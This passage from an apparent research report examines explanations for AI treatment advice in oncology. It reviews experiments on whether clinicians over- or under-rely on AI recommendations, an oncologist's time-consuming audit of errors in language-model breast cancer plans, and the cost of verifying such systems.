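The biomarker result is harder to dismiss because the raters' scores agreed best with the automatic ones on those cases (kappa 0.67), and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got only about half of the possible points. Incomplete changes to the records may have lowered these scores too, and no independent clinician had approved Turk's scoring rules. Still, the result gives a hospital good reason to run the same test, with carefully edited records, before it trusts advice that depends on a biomarker.

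Turk also compared these scores with how well each model matched expert recommendations. GPT-5 matched the experts best but ranked fourth at responding to changed facts, while Grok 4.20 matched them worst and ranked first. With only six models, this pattern could easily be chance (P = 0.36), but it illustrates that a model can often match experts without responding much to the individual patient's record.

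### Should doctors rely on explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should build readable models for decisions like these. She reasoned that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places, because one that was right everywhere would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. The user cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. She also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate, arguing that simple and complex models often do about equally well on structured data with meaningful features.

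Evidence from oncology supports the first point but is mixed on the second. A board that disagrees with Oncoguide can find the branch responsible, which it couldn't do with a SHAP chart for a neural network. In the lymphoma thesis, models that used clinical variables predicted survival slightly better than the network that read scans, and their explanations were more stable. But Ladbury and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which a complex model predicted survival significantly better than the standard readable one. Artera's prostate cancer test works from biopsy images, and nobody has named features that would let a doctor do the same calculation by hand. Rudin proposes that developers should not use a complex model if a readable one performs as well, a rule that would still allow such a test.

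Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can describe in general how a system works but cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. An explanation may itself be wrong, and doctors tend to read their own reasoning into it. The researchers would rely instead on thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals and in different groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe many drugs because trials showed that they work, even if nobody fully understands how.

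Artera's hormone therapy test supports their side. Its results are credible because, in a randomized trial, hormone therapy lowered the risk of metastasis much more in men with a positive result than in the rest. A heat map of the biopsy slide could not have shown this, and even a convincing one would not have made the test credible if the trial had found no difference.

Validation has limits too, because it measures performance over a group. A system that is right for 97% of patients can still recommend bevacizumab for a man who is bleeding, and his doctor can't tell from the average score that this recommendation is wrong. Validation also applies only to the version that researchers tested.

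Defenders of explanations value them mainly for finding a model's faults. Lu and colleagues argue that explaining a wrong or discriminatory prediction lets developers audit the model, correct it and make it fairer. For example, an explanation might show that a predicted recurrence risk depended mostly on a hospital code. That would expose a shortcut that good accuracy at the same hospital could hide. Doctors can catch simpler errors, such as when an explanation lists an involved lymph node that the patient does not have.

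Explanations can also uncover patterns worth investigating. Ladbury and colleagues describe a study of prostate cancer in which SHAP charts showed worse survival in men who had aggressive-looking tumors but very low levels of PSA, a blood marker that usually rises with the amount of cancer. A clinician who expected risk to rise steadily with PSA would want to know whether the low values were recording errors or a real sign of dangerous disease. The charts cannot answer that question, but researchers can investigate it in other patients' data.

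This is the defenders' strongest argument, and Ghassemi and her colleagues allow for it, since finding a fault across thousands of records requires only a general description of how the model behaves. The harder disagreement is about what helps a doctor with one patient. If the invented patient's oncologist wants to know whether the model has the patient's record right, a readable formula or a faithful attribution will help, but a validation study will not. To find out whether chemotherapy would lower the risk by 4 points, she needs evidence from randomized trials.

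## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

An explanation that leaves out much of what drove the advice could still be useful if it made clinicians more suspicious of wrong advice than of right advice. To test this, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and compare the decisions of those who see an explanation with the decisions of those who don't. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, where the right answer is easier to establish than in treatment.

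### Two kinds of mistake

Clinicians overrely on a system when they accept wrong advice and underrely on it when they reject right advice. A single accuracy figure can hide a change in either.

Suppose each case has two options and a system picks the right one in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, doctors accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. They decide correctly in 76 cases, accepting right advice in 64 and rejecting wrong advice in 12. The developers then add an explanation that makes all the advice more convincing. Doctors now accept 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and decide correctly in 76 + 6 = 82 cases.

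Accuracy has risen by 6 points, but the doctors have become worse at telling good advice from bad. They now follow wrong advice in 14 cases instead of 8, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 40 points to 25. At a hospital where the system was right only half the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. It raises accuracy only where the system is right more than two-thirds of the time, and a doctor may not know whether that is true for her own patients.

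Researchers need to report separately how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. They also need to know what each clinician would have decided alone, because some who accept right advice would have reached the same answer without it.

### Skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12 in the first experiment and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 in the second.

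The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three each added a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed lay participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
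|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised their performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the written explanation would be better than the bare prediction only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

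Lay participants trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case, an AI model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma. A second model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for that prediction, describing the mole's uneven shape as a warning sign.

The physicians' results were different. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was larger with the prediction alone (25.8 points) than with the written explanation (17.7 points), but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favor of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favor of the explanation.

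Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about 2 points, and the researchers conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. This conclusion is doubtful because the physicians were so rarely right to begin with. If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her accuracy doesn't change. To show resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

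They also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were somewhat more likely than the physicians to answer incorrectly on every case the AI got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. That may be true, but people who know less dermatology would get fewer of those cases right even without an AI.

One result favors the written explanations. Physicians who saw them were better at judging when they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because doctors who know they are unsure can ask a colleague.

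### Radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

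Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The smaller gains from the standard answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

The researchers conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. The next table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, depending on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. Where GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the table counts only the top one.

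| Output | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than the standard answer did. They followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% without it. The clearest difference was in cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the standard answer, so flaws in the reasoning apparently did not deter them.

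Showing GPT-4's reasoning seems to protect radiologists from wrong advice only when compared with showing a list of five diagnoses. With the list, radiologists followed most of the wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. GPT-4 did not make its mistakes on exactly the same cases in every format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

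Some of the 7.2 points also came from better advice. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed about 90% of its correct diagnoses. When its diagnosis was wrong, at most about 70% to 75% of radiologists were right, and possibly none were. One more correct diagnosis in 20 would therefore raise radiologists' accuracy by roughly 1 to 4.5 points, even if the reasoning had no effect on their judgment.

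Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right (P = 0.016). But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

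### Do the two experiments conflict?

The results point in opposite directions, but both are imprecise. The dermatology result is compatible with a benefit of up to 4.4 points from written explanations, and the radiology result with a benefit as small as 0.3 points. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a true benefit of 2 or 3 points.

If the effects do differ, the most likely reason is that the advice varied in one study but not in the other. Xu and colleagues gave every group predictions from the same AI and changed only the display. Spitzer and colleagues let the advice change with the explanation, as it would in practice, and step-by-step reasoning came with slightly better diagnoses. In the example they print, the standard answer also links the scan findings to the diagnosis, in three short paragraphs, so their experiment mostly compares a long explanation with a short one.

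The radiologists may also have found the reasoning easier to check. If it mentioned masses in the liver, they could look for them in the case description and on the scan. The primary care physicians had only a photograph and had to decide whether a rash looked the way the text described it. Unlike the radiologists, they were also working outside their specialty.

In cancer care, a risk model with a separate explanation resembles the dermatology experiment, and a language model that argues for its own recommendation resembles the radiology one. A hospital that asks a language model for reasons should therefore check both whether asking for them changes the advice and how doctors respond to it.

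### Prescribing

Doctors can benefit from an explanation only if they look at it. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite with a mannequin and a working monitor. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw an AI's recommended doses beside four kinds of explanation and could change their prescriptions. The researchers had deliberately made some of the recommendations dangerous.

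The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe advice for each patient, which they list as a limitation. Looking harder at the explanations therefore would not have helped doctors tell the two kinds of advice apart. The study shows that doctors notice an extreme dose without help, but it cannot show whether a good explanation would help them notice a subtler mistake.

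In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested advice on antidepressants with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Five experts scored 24 drugs for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones. The clinicians then chose drugs with right advice, wrong advice or no advice. The advice came with different explanations or none.

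Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the fall with wrong advice was statistically significant. They scored lowest, 0.262, when wrong advice came with an explanation listing four features from the patient's history. This was significantly lower than their score without advice, but not significantly lower than the 0.298 they scored with wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this explanation did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weak evidence that it made the advice more harmful.

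Underreliance on the advice was the larger problem. A clinician who followed the advice whenever it was right would have scored 1 in those cases. Clinicians who followed all the advice, right and wrong, would have averaged 0.667, but those who saw the advice averaged 0.356.

Some participants may not have paid much attention. The researchers recruited them through social media over two days and paid each one with a $20 gift card. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking one of the 24 drugs at random. Those who were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time.

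### Patients with cancer

Evidence from cancer care is scarcer. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynecologic oncology, notes that the field has little direct evidence on overreliance.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) tested CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. They showed 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals ten invented patients, five with the tool's score alone and then five with an explanation too. The explanation included a SHAP chart of the features behind the score and a plot of earlier patients. Each set contained one planted error, in which the tool wrongly advised sending the patient home.

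With the score alone, 15 of the 23 participants (65%) sent home a man whose kidneys were failing after chemotherapy. With the explanation, 11 (48%) sent home a woman who also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. The explanation may have helped, but these were different patients and everyone saw them in the same order, so participants could have found the second error easier to spot or become more careful with practice.

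The tool made both mistakes because it assessed only how severe the COVID-19 was and left out emergencies caused by cancer treatment. A SHAP chart cannot show a danger that the model leaves out, so participants had to notice the omission themselves.

Participants also seemed to agree with the tool faster when they saw the explanation. Those who followed the tool took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Those who went against the tool took 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers see a risk that explanations reassure people who already agree with the tool, but they say practice may also have made the later decisions faster.

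### When a model contradicts a trial

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied treatment choices for multiple myeloma, a cancer of cells in the bone marrow. Of the 32 physicians they recruited, half were residents in internal medicine and only three were fully trained specialists in blood diseases and cancer. Each physician considered 12 versions of a case involving a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma and chose between two unnamed treatments, labelled "red" and "blue".

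The physicians first saw an invented randomized trial, in which the red treatment always gave better survival with similar side effects, and chose a treatment. They then saw a model's predictions for the individual patient and chose again. They chose a third time after reading how well the training data represented patients like him and how the model had performed in validation.

In six versions, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, which contradicted the trial. The table shows how many physicians changed their choice after seeing the model's predictions.

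| Patient met the trial's entry criteria | Training data included similar patients | Side effects predicted by the model | Changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Similar | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | Similar | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar | 72% |
| No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

In the first five versions, a majority moved from red to blue before they had learned anything about the model's training or validation. In the fifth, the researchers then told them that the model had not learned from similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only 3 of the 32 changed their choice again.

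Nobody had defined a right answer, so a switch was not necessarily overreliance, although the researchers lean toward that interpretation. The fifth patient did not meet the trial's entry criteria either, so returning to red was not clearly better than staying with blue. The switches for the first patient are more worrying, because the trial did apply to him and two-thirds of the physicians still gave up the treatment it supported. The trial was randomized, while a model that learns from ordinary patient records is open to confounding by indication. However, the patient had high-risk genetic changes, and the treatment may help such patients less than it helped the trial's participants on average.

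The study also bears on the proposal by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that doctors should rely on validation instead of explanations. After reading about the model's validation, the physicians rated the model as more reliable if it had learned from similar patients and less reliable if it had not. In the last version in the table, 28% changed their choice after reading this information. However, doctors need to understand validation to rely on it, and most of these physicians could not describe the procedures they had just read about.

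### Radiotherapy doses

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) used records of patients with lung or liver cancer who were partway through radiotherapy. Radiation oncologists and residents chose a dose for the remaining sessions, then saw a recommendation from the ARCliDS software and chose again. The software also estimated how each dose would affect the chances of controlling the tumor and of harming healthy tissue, and showed how uncertain those estimates were and how the patient compared with others.

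The clinicians changed 57% of 72 lung cancer decisions and 47% of 72 liver cancer decisions, usually moving the dose toward the recommendation. Clinicians varied widely, and in the lung cancer study two of the nine never changed a dose while at least one changed every dose.

All the clinicians saw the graphs along with the recommendation, so the study cannot show what the explanation added. Some might have changed a dose after a second look even without advice. There is also no way to score the changes, because outcomes are available only for the treatment each patient received, as Niraula and colleagues wrote in the preprint. The 13 clinicians agreed with one another more often after seeing the advice, but that would happen whether the advice was good or bad.

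### Novices and experts

In the breast cancer study by McNamara and colleagues, seeing Watson for Oncology's options raised agreement with it only among nonspecialists. The three breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions, and the ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers changed 39%. The share of nonspecialists' choices that Watson rated "recommended" or "for consideration" rose from 75.5% to 95.3%.

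The researchers describe this as an improvement in treatment decisions. But the specialists chose one of those options in only 88.5% of cases after seeing the same kind of advice. The nonspecialists therefore agreed with Watson more often than the specialists did, and probably followed it in some cases where a specialist would not have. The comparison is rough because the doctors saw different selections of cases.

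Seven of the 88 cases produced 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. In one, Watson recommended hormonal treatment for an 85-year-old woman with cancer in five lymph nodes, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The specialists did not change their minds in these seven cases after seeing Watson's options. The best evidence of whether the other oncologists learned something from Watson or were merely persuaded by it would be their choices in the same cases.

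### What clinicians say and what they do

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) asked 204 US oncologists what they would do if an FDA-approved model chose a different regimen from the one they had planned. The most common answer, given by 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Oncologists at academic hospitals were more likely than others to say they would follow the model or leave the choice to the patient.

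Presenting both options respects the patient's preferences if both treatments are reasonable and differ mainly in their side effects. It is a poor solution if one is a mistake, because the patient is even less able than the oncologist to tell which. In the same survey, 84.8% said that oncologists must be able to explain a model that helps choose treatment, but only 23.0% said that patients must be able to explain it too. Among oncologists who did not think patients needed to be able to explain the model, 34.5% would still let the patient choose between the model's recommendation and the oncologist's.

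The surveyed oncologists stated intentions, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that these predict behavior. In the myeloma study, most physicians switched to the treatment the model favored when that choice contradicted the trial's survival result, although they had no patient to consult and had to pick one treatment. ASTuTE, the Australian study of Artera's prostate cancer test, is closer to what the oncologists described. In that study, real patients and their doctors decided together, and more than a quarter of their plans changed.

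Clinicians' opinions of explanations are no more reliable a guide to whether the explanations help. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of particular explanations did not match how often they looked at them. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, 91% of participants considered explanations of individual recommendations important. After seeing the explanations, 57% reported no change in how well they understood when and why the tool was wrong, and 17% reported understanding it less well. A vendor's survey showing that doctors like an explanation is therefore little evidence that it helps them.

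### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many researchers want doctors to commit to a judgment before they see the system's output. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half the participants to diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction. The other half saw the prediction from the start and later reconsidered the case with the prediction hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for physicians and for lay participants.

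The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's prediction, because a larger share of the people who saw it first got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong. Among physicians, the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, for those who saw written explanations. But the experiment split 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people. Each physician also saw only two or three wrong predictions.

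The physicians in the myeloma study and the clinicians in the radiotherapy study all recorded a choice before they saw the advice. They still changed many of their decisions after seeing it, which would be welcome if the advice was good.

Having doctors commit to a judgment before they see advice protects them from wrong advice, but it may also make them ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but did little if they saw them afterward.

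The best reason to have doctors record their treatment choice before they see the system's advice is that the hospital can then identify the decisions the advice changed. It can ask independent experts whether those changes were improvements. It can also tell which doctors already agreed with the advice and which changed their minds to match it.

Xu and colleagues suggest automatically asking for a second human opinion when the advice substantially changes a doctor's assessment. This would direct attention to the right cases, but it could be a lot of work, because about half of all decisions changed in the radiotherapy study.

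### Other remedies

Changing the form of the advice might help. Hussain and colleagues cite research by Adam and others in which telling clinicians what to do biased their decisions more than describing what the model had found. Hussain's group therefore showed physicians predicted outcomes instead of recommendations, but most still followed the model in most of the cases where it contradicted the trial. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed many of the wrong diagnoses at the top of ranked lists, which is a reason for caution about that format.

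Clinicians often ask to see how uncertain a prediction is. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, 22 of 23 clinicians wanted this, and fewer wanted to know which features had contributed to the prediction. The radiotherapy software in Niraula and colleagues' study showed uncertainty, but the study had no comparison group that used the software without seeing it. Whether showing uncertainty helps clinicians reject bad advice about cancer treatment remains untested.

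The timing of warnings may matter more. In the myeloma study, doctors saw the prediction before a notice that the model had not learned from similar patients, and in one of the clearest cases the notice changed almost no one's choice. Developers could show the notice first or have the software withhold its prediction for such patients. Withholding it would be safer if the software can reliably recognize these patients, because doctors cannot follow advice they do not see, but it would also remove advice that might have been right.

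In Hantel and colleagues' survey, 76.5% of oncologists felt responsible for protecting patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could judge how representative a model's data were. Nearly all (93.1%) thought they would benefit from training, but Hussain and colleagues cite research showing that training does not reliably stop people from deferring to automated advice. General knowledge of machine learning may not help much either. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who reported knowing more about machine learning chose slightly worse drugs, though inattentive participants could have produced that result.

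A convincing test of any of these remedies in cancer treatment would need planted errors, which researchers can use only in simulations. An independent panel would have to agree in advance which recommendations were wrong, and researchers would have to assign the remedy at random. Suppose doctors normally accept 40% of wrong recommendations and a remedy lowers this to 30%. Detecting that difference with the usual targets for statistical significance and power would take about 350 decisions about wrong advice in each group. If each doctor saw three planted errors, each group would need nearly 120 doctors, and somewhat more because the same doctor's decisions tend to be similar. The myeloma study had 32 physicians and the radiotherapy study had 13.

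## How long does it take to check a recommendation?

An oncologist who doubts a system's advice can open the cited papers, reread the guideline and compare each statement with the patient's record. This should catch more errors than reading the explanation alone, but it takes a specialist's time. In a Brazilian study, an oncologist who did this for ten breast cancer plans spent an average of more than an hour and a half on each.

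### Seventy-two patients from Curitiba

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (July 2026) covered 72 patients with invasive breast cancer from a private clinic in Curitiba, 18 at each stage from I to IV. The researchers chose patients whose records clearly stated their oncologist's decisions. Medical students supervised by a physician summarized each case, and language models used the summaries to propose drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

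The researchers needed a way to score these plans. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the summaries, the oncologists' actual decisions and access to the medical literature, and had it write 1,147 scoring criteria, between 11 and 27 per case. The models under test did not see the decisions. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a plan should not contain. A grading model judged which criteria each plan met, and the score for a case was:

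score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose the criteria for the invented patient gave 10 points for ordering the gene test, 6 for endocrine therapy and 4 for discussing radiotherapy, and took away 8 for starting chemotherapy before the test result. A plan to order the test and endocrine therapy but start chemotherapy at once would score (10 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 0.40.

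The researchers tested five models in up to seven set-ups, from a single model without search tools to groups of agents that could search the web and medical journals. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average score, 0.594, in a set-up where it created its own helper agents and another agent checked the facts. Other recent models scored almost as well. Search tools did not always help, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse with them.

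A plan could lose points for leaving out a test that the Curitiba oncologist had ordered but another good oncologist would have skipped, so a score of 0.594 does not mean that 41% of the advice was wrong. The researchers also had not compared the automatically written criteria with criteria written by physicians. To find out what was wrong with the plans, they asked an oncologist to read some.

### Ten plans and 75 errors

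The oncologist reviewed ten plans by Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the same set-up that gave Claude its best score, and tried to verify every claim. The work took 15 hours and 45 minutes. The quickest plan took 45 minutes and the slowest two and a half hours. The oncologist found 75 errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
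| Real source, but a wrong claim about it | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated statement | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

Wrong and missing recommendations accounted for 27 of the errors, almost three per plan. Most of the others were in the reasons and citations meant to help a doctor check the advice.

A doctor who rejected every recommendation with a wrong reason would have lost good advice in the 17 cases where the recommendation was right. The researchers did not report how often a wrong recommendation came with a convincing reason, which would be more dangerous. They also did not grade the 75 errors by how much harm they could do, so many may be errors that would never have affected a patient.

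The timing comes from one oncologist, one clinic's patients and one system. Nobody repeated the review, so the oncologist may have missed errors or marked statements as wrong that a colleague would have accepted. Another reviewer might have worked faster. The check was more thorough than routine care would need, because the oncologist had to verify every claim and sort the errors into types. A treating doctor would already know the patient and many of the trials, and could skip background statements.

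Some of the limits could instead make the estimate too low. The oncologist started from tidy summaries that people had prepared, whereas a doctor using software that reads hospital records would also have to check the software's summary. Even so, 95 minutes is probably too high for an everyday check and is a better guide to how long a full audit takes.

### Minutes in ordinary care

Tumor boards spend far less time on a patient than a full check would take. Cancer Research UK (2017), in *Meeting Patients' Needs*, reported an average discussion of 3.2 minutes per patient in the British meetings its team observed. If 12 specialists attend, a discussion of that length uses about 38 minutes of their combined time, not counting preparation. A full check by one oncologist would still take two and a half times that total.

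Appointments are also short. McNamara and colleagues cite research in which the average oncology visit lasted less than 30 minutes, including the time needed to examine and talk to the patient. Two full checks would take longer than six such visits.

The time an oncologist needs to choose a treatment without software is harder to establish. The closest figure comes from the study of Watson for Oncology at Manipal Hospitals in India, in which researchers timed the work on 638 breast cancer cases. The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* reports that capturing and analyzing a patient's data manually took an average of 20 minutes, or about 12 once staff knew the cases better, compared with a median of 40 seconds for Watson.

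That makes Watson look 18 times as fast as people, but the comparison left out much of the work. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's trainers, said that a doctor needed 5 to 7 minutes to enter a patient's details into Watson, according to The ASCO Post's *Computer Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time*. In the Netherlands, Keikes and colleagues needed 10 minutes to enter their first case and about 1.5 minutes after 20 cases. Their patients were invented and the facts were already in a spreadsheet, so nobody had to search a record. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* says Watson gives advice within a minute of data entry. The 40 seconds at Manipal therefore probably covered only the software's running time, although the news reports say they included data capture.

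It is also unclear what the manual times measured. Hagen (2016), in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, describes them as the time doctors took to reach a recommendation. The ASCO Post's wording could also mean that staff were collecting the data by hand. If they were collecting it for Watson, part of the 12 to 20 minutes was time needed to use the software.

The comparison also did not include the time needed to read and check Watson's advice. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study, said it was not designed to assess Watson's effect on workflow or which recommendations were better. According to Hagen, the board reviewed its disagreements with Watson and changed its decision in 63% of them, but neither news report gives the length of those reviews.

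If Hagen's description is right, entering the data and running Watson would take about 6 to 8 minutes by Seidman's estimate, compared with 12 minutes for an experienced doctor working alone. Watson would then save time only if the doctor could read and check its advice in less than about 4 to 6 minutes.

### When does checking pay?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice, and that seeing how the system reasoned is not enough. They also argued that most decisions are hard to verify whatever explanation the system gives, and that this is why explanations so rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

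The argument can be put in terms of time. Let D be the time a doctor needs to decide without advice, V the time needed to verify the advice, and p the chance that the advice fails the check. If the doctor starts again after a failed check, the average time with the system is V + pD. Checking saves time when:

V < (1 − p) × D

If a decision takes 20 minutes and the advice fails a quarter of the time, a check must take less than 15 minutes to save time on average. If the decision takes 12 minutes and half the advice fails, the check must take less than 6 minutes. A 95-minute check would not save time on either decision, even if the advice were always right.

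A doctor who finds one mistake in a long plan may correct it without starting again, so the formula can overstate the time lost to a failed check. Advice that takes extra time to check can still be worth checking if it improves the decision. In the small head and neck cancer study, a model identified a missing follow-up examination for one of 17 patients. Checking the advice for all 17 at 95 minutes each would have taken a hospital about 27 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the examination would have shown and what else the specialists could have done with the time.

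In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects people's reliance on it. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves. People also relied less on wrong advice when the researchers offered more money for right answers, which suggests they were weighing whether checking was worth the effort.

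This may explain some of the disappointing results with clinicians. If an explanation takes as long to check as the decision itself, a busy doctor has little reason to use it. But a maze is an unusually favorable case, because participants could see whether a path reached the exit without crossing a wall, and they needed no professional knowledge to do so.

Some parts of a treatment plan are quick to check. A doctor can check a recommendation for a HER2-targeted drug against the patient's HER2 result in seconds. But to confirm that one of two acceptable regimens is better, she has to compare the evidence for both, which is most of the work of choosing between them without advice.

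Omissions, such as the 12 that the Brazilian oncologist found, also take a long time to check for, because the doctor needs her own list of what the plan should contain. A standard checklist for each cancer and stage would make them quicker to spot, but it would cover only the steps its writers anticipated.

### The cost of an audit

A hospital could instead check a sample of recommendations thoroughly and, if the results were good enough, let doctors rely on the system with a lighter check. This audit would only show how often experts find serious errors in the advice, so outcome trials would still have to test whether following it helps patients.

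Suppose the audit covers n randomly chosen cases and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a review of 300 cases finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. Reviewing that many at the Brazilian oncologist's pace would take about 475 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work. The next table gives the review time for other error rates.

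| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 2% | 150 | 236 |
| 1% | 300 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,725 |

These figures assume that the reviewer finds no serious errors. A single one would raise the number of cases needed to show a rate below 1% from 300 to about 474, and reviewing them would take nearly 750 hours. Good systems would often fail the first attempt. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have a 22% chance of making no serious errors in 300 cases. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 74%.

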